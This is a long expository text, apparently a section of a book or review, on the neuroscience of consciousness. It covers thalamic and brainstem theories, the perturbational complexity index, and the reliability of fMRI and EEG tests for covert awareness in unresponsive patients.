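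Although animals can stay awake without most of the thalamus, stimulating one part of it, the central lateral nucleus, can wake them from anaesthesia. This nucleus receives signals from the brainstem's arousal system and connects with frontal and parietal cortex. In *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex*, Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues (2020) implanted electrodes in the nucleus and both cortical regions in two macaques. They kept the animals under stable anaesthesia for at least two hours, then passed current through the thalamus and scored signs of arousal before, during and after each of 261 periods of stimulation.

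When the stimulation worked, the monkeys opened their eyes, blinked, reached out with their arms and reacted more to a pinch on the toe. The changes began and ended with the current. Stimulation worked best near the centre of the nucleus, and only a rate of 50 pulses per second worked reliably. At that rate, 55 of 226 periods of stimulation reached the researchers' threshold for arousal. The average arousal score was 4.7 in those 55 periods and 0.8 in the rest.

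The recordings suggest how the current had this effect. During both sleep and anaesthesia, neurons in the central lateral nucleus and the deep layers of the cortex fired less than during wakefulness, while neurons in the other cortical layers did not. Successful stimulation made deep-layer neurons in parietal cortex fire more. It also restored some of the coordinated activity between cortical layers, and between frontal and parietal cortex, that anaesthesia had reduced.

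*Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, an August 2026 review, describes another monkey experiment in which location mattered. Stimulating the central thalamus roused the animals and restored the brain's response to unexpected patterns of sound, but stimulating the ventrolateral thalamus had no comparable effect. *Thalamus and consciousness*, a 2025 systematic review, describes an awake primate in which stimulating the central thalamus at certain frequencies instead produced lapses resembling absence seizures, in which a person briefly stares and stops responding.

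These experiments show that the central thalamus can strongly influence arousal, but not that consciousness arises there. The current may have replaced the signals that anaesthesia had stopped the brainstem from sending, and many other things can rouse an animal, including stimulation of nerves outside the brain. The monkeys also could not report what, if anything, they experienced. (Doctors have tried similar stimulation as a treatment for brain injury.)

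### The thalamus at the moment of seeing

If the thalamus only kept the cortex awake, its activity should not depend on whether an awake person notices a faint picture. Zepeng Fang and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *Science* study, which Neuroscience News summarises in *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified*. Five people with severe chronic headaches had electrodes in several parts of the thalamus and in prefrontal cortex. They looked at striped patterns so faint that they saw them only some of the time, and moved their eyes to report whether they had seen them. The patients made matching eye movements whether or not they had seen the pattern, and Stockart and colleagues add that the patients could not prepare their answers during a delay after it appeared.

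In the thalamus, activity in the intralaminar nuclei (which include the central lateral nucleus) and the medial nuclei differed between seen and unseen patterns, and the difference appeared earlier and was stronger than in prefrontal cortex. When people saw the pattern, slow rhythms in these nuclei became coordinated with activity in prefrontal cortex, and the thalamus seemed to lead. A classifier trained on recordings from the thalamus and lateral prefrontal cortex predicted whether the person had seen the pattern better than it predicted the pattern's contrast or which way the person would look.

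Fang and colleagues concluded that these nuclei act as a gate for conscious perception. *Neural mechanism of conscious perception for potential clinical applications* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with that study, goes further and says the study overturned the traditional view of the cortex as the centre of conscious perception. That claim is too strong, because doctors had chosen the electrode sites for medical reasons (PsyPost, *Neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness*), and comparing the thalamus with the prefrontal cortex cannot show whether the visual cortex responded before either of them.

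In *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*, Stockart and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the thalamus of seven patients during a task with faint faces. They reported that a signal in the intralaminar thalamus distinguished seen from unseen faces. This signal came after the visual awareness negativity at the back of the head and before the P3b. The thalamus may therefore help to pass on or strengthen a perception that has begun to form in visual cortex.

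The effect also occurs with touch. In *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings*, patients who were awake during brain surgery said whether they felt faint touches on the palm. Some neurons in the thalamus fired differently depending on whether the patient felt the touch. There is also some causal evidence from *Role of thalamus in human conscious perception* (2025), in which ultrasound aimed at the lower front part of the thalamus made healthy people more sensitive to faint objects.

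So the thalamus does more than keep the cortex awake. But even with the delay, the patients in Fang's study still had to decide whether they had seen anything. The signal also seems to indicate whether a person saw something more than it indicates what they saw, so it would fail Chalmers's test for a content correlate.

### Merker's case for the brainstem

In *Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis* (2024), Akbari, van Erp and Fisher summarise the standard view that the brainstem regulates arousal and the cortex provides awareness. On this view, the brainstem is an enabling condition for consciousness. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) that it is much more than that.

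An animal has only one body, so it must keep combining information about its surroundings, its needs and the actions open to it. Merker thinks the upper brainstem does this, and that the result is the core of consciousness. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige explain that, on his account, the cortex still supplies much of its content.

Merker's best-known evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, a rare condition in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres. Doctors often classify these children as vegetative because they have so little cortex (Cottier, 2026, *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*). In 2004, Merker spent a week with five of them and their families. He described children who smiled and laughed, fussed when upset, turned towards sounds, and responded differently to familiar people and favourite tunes.

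Merker also drew on older work, which SelfAwarePatterns' *Is the brainstem conscious?* (2019) recounts. Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper removed large areas of cortex from people who were awake under local anaesthetic, and the removals never seemed to interrupt consciousness. Removing the visual cortex on one side makes a cat ignore half of its visual field, but certain further damage to the upper brainstem restores some of its responses. This recovery, called the Sprague effect, suggests that the brainstem could still guide the cat's behaviour and that the first injury had suppressed this ability.

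The surgical cases show that consciousness can survive the loss of many different pieces of cortex, which fits the failure to find a single critical site among the 171 cortical lesions. But each patient still had plenty of cortex left. The cats may have recovered only something like blindsight.

Supporters of the cortical view have two main replies to the evidence from these children. One is that "without a cortex" is an exaggeration. Some cortical tissue often survives, the amount varies from child to child, and a scan that shows the tissue cannot establish what it does. Merker answered that the surviving tissue is unlikely to explain much of the children's behaviour, because it tends to be in visual areas and the children usually respond better to sounds than to sights. His answer is reasonable, but it relies on a typical pattern, and ruling out a cortical contribution would require measuring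 both brain activity and behaviour in the same children.

The other reply is that smiling, crying and turning towards a voice do not prove experience. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point out, in discussing other organisms, that very different systems can behave similarly. Families may also read more into a child's expressions than a stranger would. However, people infer experience in healthy babies from much the same behaviour, and the usual reason for not doing so here is the missing cortex. Using that reason to defend the cortical view would assume that experience requires a cortex, which is what its defenders need to show.

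Doctors should therefore not treat a missing cortex as proof that a child feels nothing. But these children are weaker evidence about how experience arises in other people, because a brainstem that develops without a normal cortex may take on unusual functions. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* calls the brainstem hypothesis "a distinctly minority view" but accepts that current evidence does not exclude it. Some supporters extend the hypothesis to fetuses. *When does consciousness arise?* (2026) suggests that a primitive form of feeling may begin in the last three months of pregnancy, because structures below the cortex develop early.

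### The argument from pain

Marshall Devor and Mark Baron, who study pain and anaesthesia, set out what they call the Brainstem Theory of Consciousness in *The Neuroscientist* in 2026. Their case starts with evidence about pain. Devor argued in *Pain, cortex, and consciousness* (2007) that painful stimuli activate several areas of cortex, but electrically stimulating those areas does not cause pain. Epileptic activity that spreads through the cortex does not cause pain either, and damage to the cortex does not abolish it. Devor notes in another commentary that stimulating or damaging cortex does have striking effects on sight, hearing, smell and touch.

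Baron and Devor (2022), in *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem*, infer that conscious experience, at least of pain, arises below the cortex. Baron, Minert and Devor (2025), in *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience*, argue that recognising a face takes a great deal of processing, whereas the message of pain, to fight or flee, is available as soon as the signal reaches the central nervous system. They propose that consciousness began with pain, and that the cortex evolved later to supply the same ancient circuits with more complex information. Devor, Koukoui and Baron (2022), in *Searching in the wrong place*, describe those circuits as "a still-enigmatic consciousness generator" that may be in the brainstem.

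Experiments with anaesthetics seem to support them. Baron and Devor (2023), in *From molecule to oblivion*, report that tiny amounts of certain anaesthetics make animals unconscious when injected into one small area of the brainstem, and that animals with damage there are much less sensitive to the same drugs given in the ordinary way. They conclude that these drugs work mainly through this area rather than by suppressing the whole brain. But Grady and colleagues point out that destroying the area, or silencing it with other drugs, does not stop animals from being awake. The area may be able to turn consciousness off, but consciousness is unlikely to arise there.

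The argument from stimulation has the same weakness as the one about prefrontal cortex, because a single electrode may not be able to reproduce a pattern spread across several areas. Stimulation also does cause pain in rare cases, mainly around the insula. Losing one cortical area might spare pain because other areas can do the same job. *The Consciousness of Pain* (Sgourdou, 2022) ties the experience of pain to activity in parts of the thalamus and cortex and to the interaction between them, which would fit these results.

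Even if pain arises below the cortex, sight may not. Devor's contrast between pain and the other senses is evidence that the cortex matters more directly for seeing and hearing. Devor and his colleagues can reply that the cortex only prepares visual information for a generator of experience elsewhere, but then they need evidence that visual experience depends on brainstem activity for more than staying awake.

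Grady and colleagues note that some animals with a complete cut through the midbrain gradually regained waking rhythms in the cortex over the following month, and that stimulating the basal forebrain can produce similar rhythms in such animals immediately. Other parts of the brain can apparently replace some of what the brainstem normally supplies, which is easier to explain if the brainstem supplies arousal than if it generates experience. But waking rhythms do not prove that the animal is conscious, and a forebrain cut off from the body below has almost no way to show that it is.

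## Measuring the brain's response to a magnetic pulse in sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury

Doctors usually judge whether someone is conscious by speaking to them or pinching them and watching for a response. That can miss a person who is conscious but cannot hear, understand or move. Researchers have developed a test that needs none of these abilities. They excite a small patch of cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the resulting brain activity is. The activity is complex in people who are awake or who later report a dream, and simple in people in deep sleep or under most of the anaesthetics tested. It is also complex in some patients diagnosed as vegetative.

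### The pulse in wakefulness and deep sleep

The test combines EEG with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic field that makes neurons in the cortex beneath it fire. Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues (2005), in *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep*, used it on six people as they fell asleep. They aimed the coil at the right premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, and delivered a pulse about every two seconds.

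When the volunteers were awake, the cortex under the coil responded within about 15 milliseconds. Activity then moved between connected areas in both hemispheres for about 300 milliseconds. In non-REM sleep the first response was roughly twice as large, but it stayed where it began and died out within 150 milliseconds.

During sleep, neurons in the cortex still fire at close to their waking rate on average, and sounds still reach the cortex. But it seems to lose the ability to pass signals on, probably because its neurons fall silent for a moment after a burst of activity. These silences become more likely as the brainstem's arousal system reduces its output, which would help explain how the brainstem can control consciousness without producing it.

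A sound or a touch would be a less direct test, because the signal has to pass through the sense organs and usually the thalamus, and a waking person would notice it and think about it. Massimini's volunteers said they were not aware of the magnetic pulse. The coil clicks, so experimenters mask the sound with noise played through earphones.

### Calculating the index

Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, turned this contrast into a single number, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). They calculated it in six steps:

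1. Deliver the pulses and record the EEG. Averaging about 150 responses removes most activity that has nothing to do with the pulse.
2. Estimate which parts of the cortex produced the voltages at the scalp.
3. Find the significant responses, meaning activity in the first 300 milliseconds that stands out from the activity before the pulse.
4. Turn the result into a grid, with a row for each point on the cortex and a column for each moment. A significant response is a 1 and anything else is a 0.
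5. Measure how far the grid can be compressed, using a method called Lempel–Ziv complexity.
6. Normalise the result, so that grids with different proportions of 1s can be compared.

Two short strings show how the compression step works. Each has 16 digits, and eight of them are 1s:

- Repetitive: 0 | 1 | 01010101010101
- Varied: 0 | 1 | 10 | 001 | 0111 | 00011

The bars divide each string, read from left to right, into pieces. A piece ends as soon as it differs from every sequence that started earlier in the string, including sequences that overlap it. In the repetitive string, every digit after the second matches the one two places before it, so the string has only three pieces. The varied string has six.

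The index is *c* × log₂*L* ÷ (*L* × *H*), where *c* is the number of pieces and *L* the number of digits. *H* is the source entropy, −*p* log₂*p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of 1s. *H* equals 1 when half the digits are 1s, and about 0.29 when only 5% are. Without dividing by *H*, a grid of mostly 0s would get a low score just for having few 1s. The formula gives 0.75 for the repetitive string and 1.5 for the varied one. Strings this short give inflated values, whereas a very long random string would score about 1.

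The index can be low because the response stays local, so the 1s bunch together in a few rows, or because it spreads widely but takes the same form everywhere, so many rows are nearly identical. Casali and colleagues produced both patterns in one sleeping volunteer. A weak pulse caused a brief local response and a stronger one caused a slow wave across much of the cortex, but the index was below 0.25 both times. It was 0.51 when the same person was awake.

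The table gives the ranges they found in 32 healthy people and 20 patients.

| Condition | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam, unresponsive | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Xenon, unresponsive | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Propofol, unresponsive | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Propofol, drowsy but responsive | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
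| Recently emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, and the two tested could communicate only by moving their eyes up and down. Their normal scores suggest that the index does not depend on being able to move. In healthy people, stimulating different parts of the cortex made no significant difference to the index. But the gap between the vegetative and minimally conscious patients was only 0.01, and each group had only six people.

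### Unresponsive but conscious

In the anaesthesia experiments, Casali and colleagues treated people as unconscious when they stopped responding. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a 2026 review, explains that this assumption is unsafe because consciousness is distinct from both connectedness (experiencing one's surroundings) and responsiveness. A dreamer is conscious but disconnected, while a paralysed patient who can hear the surgeon is conscious and connected but cannot respond.

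In the 1970s, Michael Tunstall introduced a way to detect the second kind of patient. Many operations require a drug that paralyses the muscles. In the isolated forearm technique, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm before giving this drug, to keep it from reaching the hand. Someone then asks the patient to squeeze with that hand.

A surprising number of patients respond during anaesthesia. The ketamine review cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point. The pooled estimates were 19.7% while the anaesthetic was taking effect and 31.2% during the rest of the anaesthesia. *General Anesthesia*, a 2019 review, reports a lower rate of 5% just after doctors had put a breathing tube in the windpipe, although the rate was higher in younger patients. Timing probably explains part of the difference, since a patient who is asked repeatedly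 has more chances to respond.

What these patients experience is unclear. According to *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, they do not spontaneously move their free hand to raise the alarm, as a frightened person presumably would. They may be conscious but calm, or too drowsy to start an action, and some responses might be automatic. Very few patients remember anything afterwards, so a lack of memories is poor evidence that someone was unconscious.

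Ketamine can separate consciousness from responsiveness, because people given enough of it stop responding but often report dreams when they wake. The PCI should therefore stay high under ketamine if it measures consciousness, but fall as it does under other anaesthetics if it measures responsiveness. Sarasso, Boly and colleagues tested this in *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (2015). They gave each drug to six volunteers, 18 in total, until none of them reacted to anything.

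| Drug | Average PCI awake | Average PCI unresponsive | Reports on waking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.50 | 0.24 | No experiences |
| Xenon | 0.47 | 0.17 | No experiences, though one person had a vague impression of feeling something just before waking |
| Ketamine | 0.48 | 0.44 | Long, vivid dreams in all six |

The lowest value under ketamine, 0.35, exceeded the highest value under propofol or xenon. Propofol kept the response local, while xenon allowed a uniform slow wave to spread across the cortex. Sarasso and colleagues suggest that propofol silences neurons after the pulse by strengthening inhibition, and xenon by letting more potassium flow out of the cells, whereas ketamine has neither effect.

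The result is also relevant to the dispute over the P3b, the late wave that supporters of GNWT once took as a sign of conscious access. Sarasso and colleagues cite earlier work in which ketamine and propofol suppressed the wave equally. They suggest that the P3b reflects contact with the surroundings or the ability to carry out a task, while the PCI reflects the capacity for experience.

The dream reports after ketamine are stronger evidence than the lack of reports after propofol and xenon. Four of the six ketamine volunteers hallucinated as they came round, but they could distinguish this from a longer earlier period in which they had no sense of the room, so they probably did not invent their dreams on waking. The lack of reports is harder to interpret. Sarasso and colleagues think it unlikely that 12 healthy people, questioned within minutes, had all forgotten their experiences. But the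 forearm studies show that people can follow a command under anaesthesia and remember nothing of it. Measuring the PCI in patients who squeeze a hand during surgery would be a good further test.

Evidence from natural dreams agrees with the ketamine results, although the early evidence is thin. Casali and colleagues obtained a value of 0.46 from one person in REM sleep, who reported a dream on being woken. Comparing awakenings within one sleep stage is a stricter test. *Connectivity differences between consciousness and unconsciousness in non-rapid eye movement sleep* (2019) made this comparison using pulses to the parietal lobe. When sleepers reported an experience, their slow EEG activity had been less tightly locked to the pulse. Some of the differences in connectivity were over parietal and occipital areas, where other studies have also found activity that accompanies dreams. The experiment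 found no difference in how strongly frontal and parietal areas influenced each other.

### A cut-off for patients

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, used these conditions to set a cut-off. Their benchmark group was 150 people who were either healthy or brain-injured but able to communicate. Some were awake, some were dreaming or under ketamine, and others were in deep sleep or under anaesthetics that left them with nothing to report. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error. A new group is a fairer test, because the researchers chose the cut-off to fit this one.

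The researchers then applied the measure to 81 patients who could not communicate. They used each patient's highest value from several stimulation sites, because a pulse to damaged cortex can give a falsely low one. Of the 38 minimally conscious patients, 36 scored above the cut-off. Of the 43 vegetative patients, 13 had no measurable response to the pulse, many of them after their brains had been deprived of oxygen. Another 21 had a simple response like that of deep sleep, and the remaining nine had values in the conscious range.

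A team in Moscow later repeated the test on 24 other patients. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, found values above the same cut-off in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 vegetative ones. The analysts did not know the diagnoses. The replication was not fully independent, since Casarotto and Comanducci took part in the analysis. Half the patients had only one stimulation site, which may have made some values too low.

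Across the two studies, 47 of 50 minimally conscious patients scored in the conscious range, which is impressive given how inconsistent these patients' behaviour is. The three misses matter because those patients had also shown behavioural signs of awareness. Farisco, Pennartz and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators and criteria of consciousness*, argue that an indicator's presence suggests consciousness but its absence does not rule it out. A low PCI is therefore not proof that a patient feels nothing.

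The results from the 13 vegetative patients with high values are the hardest to interpret. If the index works as well in them as in the benchmark group, they were conscious and could not show it. Random error is an unlikely explanation, because nobody in the benchmark group's unconscious conditions scored so high. But an injured brain might keep enough working connections to produce a complex response and still lack something else that consciousness requires. Behaviour cannot show which explanation is right, and in Moscow the four vegetative patients with high values had behavioural scores similar to those of the other vegetative patients. Six months later, one of the four had become minimally conscious, two had not improved, and the researchers did not know the condition of the fourth. Even recovery would not prove that a patient had been conscious during the test.

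Newer studies have extended the method without resolving this problem. In *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit*, Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues (2026) report a single case, a critically ill patient who seemed vegetative on other advanced tests but whose response to the pulse suggested consciousness. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* (2025) notes that several studies have replicated the PCI findings, but that the test needs an extensive clinical set-up. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) explores whether spontaneous brain activity, which would be easier to measure, could be used instead. But spontaneous activity can mislead. Ketamine increased slow waves in the volunteers' spontaneous EEG, and in Moscow two minimally conscious patients had severely abnormal EEGs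 but complex responses to the pulse.

### What the number can mean

Researchers set the cut-off using data from people who could eventually say whether they had experienced anything. If some of those classed as unconscious had experiences and forgot them, low values occur in conscious people more often than the perfect score suggests. The benchmark also cannot show that 0.31 is the right cut-off for patients with severe brain injuries, for whom doctors most need one.

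A higher value also doesn't necessarily mean that someone is more conscious. *Evaluating Alzheimer's disease with the TMS-EEG perturbation complexity index* (Hagan, Buss and colleagues, 2026) applied a newer version of the index to people with early Alzheimer's disease. The patients' scores were significantly reduced, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain Stimulation Method Can Evaluate Consciousness in Alzheimer’s Disease*, although they were awake and could talk about their experiences. The disease may diminish consciousness itself, or it may damage connections that contribute to a complex response while leaving the person's experience as vivid as before.

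Supporters of IIT often cite the PCI as evidence for their theory, and it did grow out of the idea that consciousness requires brain activity to be both integrated and varied. But the PCI measures only how compressible one response is, as estimated from the scalp, and not Φ. *Integrated information theory* (2026), a critique of the theory, calls the PCI results encouraging but says they do not strongly test its distinctive claims. Weaker versions of IIT are equally compatible with the results, and arguably so is GNWT, since a workspace also needs signals to travel between distant areas. Complex activity could also be an enabling condition for consciousness rather than the state correlate itself.

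The index also does not measure the content of an experience. Volunteers dreaming under ketamine scored nearly as high as when they were awake and looking at the room. A high score in a vegetative patient therefore cannot show whether the patient is in pain, dreaming or listening to people at the bedside. Checking whether a patient understands speech requires a different test, such as asking the patient to imagine an action while a scanner records brain activity.

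## Detecting awareness in patients who cannot respond

Some patients diagnosed as vegetative can follow a spoken instruction in their heads. When asked to imagine playing tennis, they do not move, but their brain activity changes much as a healthy person's does. Researchers call this cognitive motor dissociation. A positive result suggests that the patient understood the instruction, which the brain's response to a magnetic pulse cannot show. But the tests miss most of the patients who should pass, and some ways of analysing EEG often give positive results when nobody has given an instruction.

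### Imagining tennis

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues described a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a road accident. Spoken sentences activated her language areas normally. *Can she hear me?*, a paper on experience and suffering in cognitive motor dissociation, describes a 2005 study that found similar responses in minimally conscious patients. People can process some speech during sleep or anaesthesia, so Owen and colleagues did not treat the woman's response as proof of awareness and gave her a task to perform.

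While scanning the patient's brain, the researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds and then rest, repeating this cycle several times. In other scans, they asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her home. Imagining tennis activated her supplementary motor area, a part of the frontal lobe that helps plan movements. Imagining her home activated the parahippocampal place area, which responds to buildings and scenes, along with parietal and premotor cortex. The researchers could not statistically distinguish her responses from those of 12 healthy volunteers.

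Parashkev Nachev and Masud Husain, and separately Daniel Greenberg, objected that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered this activity automatically. Owen, Coleman and colleagues replied in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007) that automatic responses to words last a few seconds and occur in areas that process words. The woman's activity lasted the full 30 seconds, stopped when she heard the cue to rest, and occurred in areas that people use to imagine movements and places. They also scanned a healthy volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" with no instruction to imagine anything, and found no sustained activity in any of these areas.

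The control group had only one volunteer. Nachev and Husain wanted proof that the brain activity could not occur without the imagining, and Owen and colleagues answered that no finite number of experiments could prove this. They were right, but experimenters can still measure how often people who are not following an instruction produce a positive result, and for many years hardly anyone did.

Martin Monti and colleagues ran the same two tasks with 54 patients in 2010, and five produced the expected patterns of brain activity. *Consensus on covert awareness* (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025) counts two of the five as vegetative and three as minimally conscious. Monti and colleagues then asked one patient yes-or-no questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. They told him to imagine playing tennis for one answer and walking around for the other. His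 brain activity matched the correct answer to five of the six questions and was too weak to interpret on the last. Nobody had managed to communicate with him at the bedside.

Someone guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. The design also weakens the objection about automatic responses. The cue was always the word "answer", but the activity differed depending on the correct answer, so the patient must have understood the question, remembered the fact and remembered which kind of imagining stood for which answer.

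### How common it is, and how often the tests miss it

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, pooled results that six centres collected from 353 adults between 2006 and 2023. Staff who did not know the scan results first examined each patient with a standard bedside scale. In these exams, 241 patients neither followed a command nor spoke intelligibly, and the other 112 did at least one of these.

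Each patient then had an fMRI test, an EEG test or both. According to Mass General Brigham's *International Study Detects Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, a patient in a typical test heard "imagine opening and closing your hand" and, 15 to 30 seconds later, an instruction to stop. The two instructions alternated for several minutes. Of the 241 patients who had not followed commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded in at least one test.

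Of those 60 patients, 32 were in the minimally conscious state, with signs of awareness such as following a moving object with their eyes. Among the 140 patients whose behaviour suggested coma or a vegetative state, 28 responded, or one in five. The response rate also differed by cause of injury, at 36% after a head injury and 9% after cardiac arrest or another loss of oxygen.

The 112 patients who had followed commands or spoken at the bedside provide a check on the tests. Most of these patients should have passed, but only 43 (38%) did. Even among the 35 who had recovered enough to use everyday objects properly or answer simple questions, only 17 passed. In the centres' earlier studies of healthy volunteers, 70% to 100% passed.

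| Tests the patient had | No commands followed at the bedside | Commands followed, or speech, at the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 responded (18%) | 10 of 32 responded (31%) |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| All patients | 60 of 241 (25%) | 43 of 112 (38%) |

Patients who had both tests needed to pass only one, which would be expected to raise their rate. But if 18% of patients pass with fMRI, 13% pass with EEG and the two results are unrelated, the rate should be about 29%. It was actually 46%, which suggests that these patients, or the centres that tested them, also differed in other ways. Centres found cognitive motor dissociation in between 2% and 45% of their patients. They used different tasks and analyses, and recruited different kinds of patients. Some tested people in intensive care within days of the injury,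 while others tested people years later whose families had contacted the researchers. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of how common the condition is among all unresponsive patients.

The fMRI and EEG tests also agreed barely more often than chance would predict. Their kappa, a measure of agreement, was between 0.02 and 0.04, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If both tests detected the same lasting ability, patients who passed one should have been more likely to pass the other. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may have fluctuated between the tests, or that the two methods measure different things. Some positive results may also have been false.

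Researchers also still disagree about what to call the condition. Schnakers and colleagues cite a review that found 25 labels for it, and most of the experts they surveyed preferred "covert awareness". "Cognitive motor dissociation" is the safer name because it describes a mismatch between two kinds of test result and leaves open what the patient experiences.

### Positive results without awareness

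An EEG recording contains a lot of data, and the signal drifts as the patient's jaw muscles tense and relax or the patient becomes drowsier. A classifier used to distinguish two sets of recordings may therefore rely on a difference that has nothing to do with the instructions given to the patient.

Damian Cruse and colleagues reported in 2011 that 3 of 16 vegetative patients could imagine moving a hand or their toes on command. Their evidence was that a classifier could distinguish the two imagined movements using the patients' EEG. The finding was important because EEG equipment is cheap and portable. Cruse and colleagues shared their data and software with another group, which reached a different conclusion.

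Cruse and colleagues had given the instructions in blocks, with many "hand" trials in a row and then many "toe" trials. Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues showed in *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"* (2013) that trials within a block resembled one another, probably because muscle activity and alertness changed slowly. Cruse and colleagues had counted every trial as independent evidence, but a dozen trials recorded while the same muscle is tense are closer to one observation than to 12. Cruse and colleagues had also tested the classifier only on neighbouring pairs of blocks. When Goldfine and colleagues paired blocks that were further apart, accuracy fell to chance or below in two of the three patients.

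With these problems accounted for, one patient still had a result that chance would produce less than 3% of the time, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of people tested. None of the 16 patients showed the drop in certain EEG rhythms that healthy people show when they imagine moving.

The reanalysis did not prove that the three patients had failed to follow the instruction. The patient who came closest to passing the correction had only four blocks of each kind, so he could have passed only if other patients had also produced strong results. Goldfine and colleagues claimed only that the method gave no convincing evidence of a response. Meanwhile, Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012) had tried a simpler method. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, they asked a patient with a 12-year diagnosis of vegetative state to try to move each hand,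 with rest periods in between, and reported signs of attempted movement.

The dispute concerned one method and three patients. In November 2026, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues tested ten methods on many more people in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*. They took EEG recordings from 974 people who had needed one for ordinary medical reasons, and analysed them as though someone had been giving commands at set times. Nobody had, so every positive result was false. They then repeated the test on 730 new patients and on 544 people in a coma about 24 hours after cardiac arrest.

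Seven of the methods gave positive results for between 0% and 6.9% of the first group. The other three did much worse:

- A method that Goldfine and colleagues had published in 2011 compares the strength of EEG rhythms during imagining and rest.
- A method from *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (du Bois and colleagues, 2026) tries many classifier settings and moments in time to find where accuracy peaks.
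- A method that Christoph Guger and colleagues published in 2018 looks for a P300 wave when the patient counts vibrations on one part of the body.

| Method | First group | New patients | Coma after cardiac arrest | Main source of the false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfine 2011 | 23.3% | 22.9% | 11.5% | Related measurements counted as independent |
| du Bois 2026 | 22.2% | 24.8% | 27.3% | Choosing the best of many settings and times |
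| Guger 2018 | 13.8% | 12.5% | 14.0% | A pass mark that is easy to reach by luck |

The Guger method uses a lenient rule. The classifier makes ten predictions, each with a one-in-eight chance of being right by luck, and the patient passes if more than 23% are correct, which means at least three. If the predictions are independent, three or more will be right by luck about 12% of the time. Repeated attempts make a chance pass more likely. Among 639 people with seven recordings each, 14.1% passed on one attempt, but 62.9% passed at least once in seven.

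The Goldfine method has a flaw similar to the one that Goldfine and colleagues later found in Cruse's work. Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected it by treating each command as a single observation. False positives then fell to 0.8% in the new patients, and the method still detected 93.4% of sessions in which people recovering from a stroke had been imagining hand movements. However, it could seldom distinguish imagined movements of the left hand from those of the right. A positive result may therefore show that a patient was engaged in some task without showing that it was the one requested. Owen's use of two distinct tasks guards against this problem.

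Cruse's 2011 method gave few false positives in new recordings, about 2%, though its rule implies 0.5%. This low rate does not answer the objection to the original three patients' results, because that objection concerned their own recordings.

Gorenshtein and colleagues rebuilt most of the methods from published descriptions, which leave many details open, so these are not the error rates of the original studies. When they rebuilt the du Bois method a second time from the same text, it gave positive results for 96.0% of one set of recordings, compared with 26.5% for the first version. Du Bois and colleagues used their rule to choose patients for further training with a brain-computer interface, a system that turns brain activity into commands for a computer. They also reported a separate check against chance, and requiring patients to pass both cut the rate from 22.2% to 2.3%. Real patients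 also hear the commands, and their brains may respond to the sound even if they don't follow the command, so the true rate of false positives could be higher or lower.

### How much a positive result should count

The chance that a patient with a positive result is aware depends on the false-positive rate, on how many aware patients the test detects and on how common awareness is among the patients tested. Bayes' rule combines them:

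P(aware, given a positive result) = (*a* × *d*) ÷ (*a* × *d* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

Here *a* is the share of tested patients who are aware, *d* is the share of aware patients the test detects, and *f* is the false-positive rate. Suppose *a* is 15% and *d* is 38%. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 patients at two false-positive rates.

| | False-positive rate 5% | False-positive rate 23% |
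|---|---|---|
| Aware, positive result | 570 | 570 |
| Not aware, positive result | 425 | 1,955 |
| Aware, negative result | 930 | 930 |
| Not aware, negative result | 8,075 | 6,545 |
| Chance of awareness after a positive result | 57% | 23% |
| Chance of awareness after a negative result | 10% | 12% |

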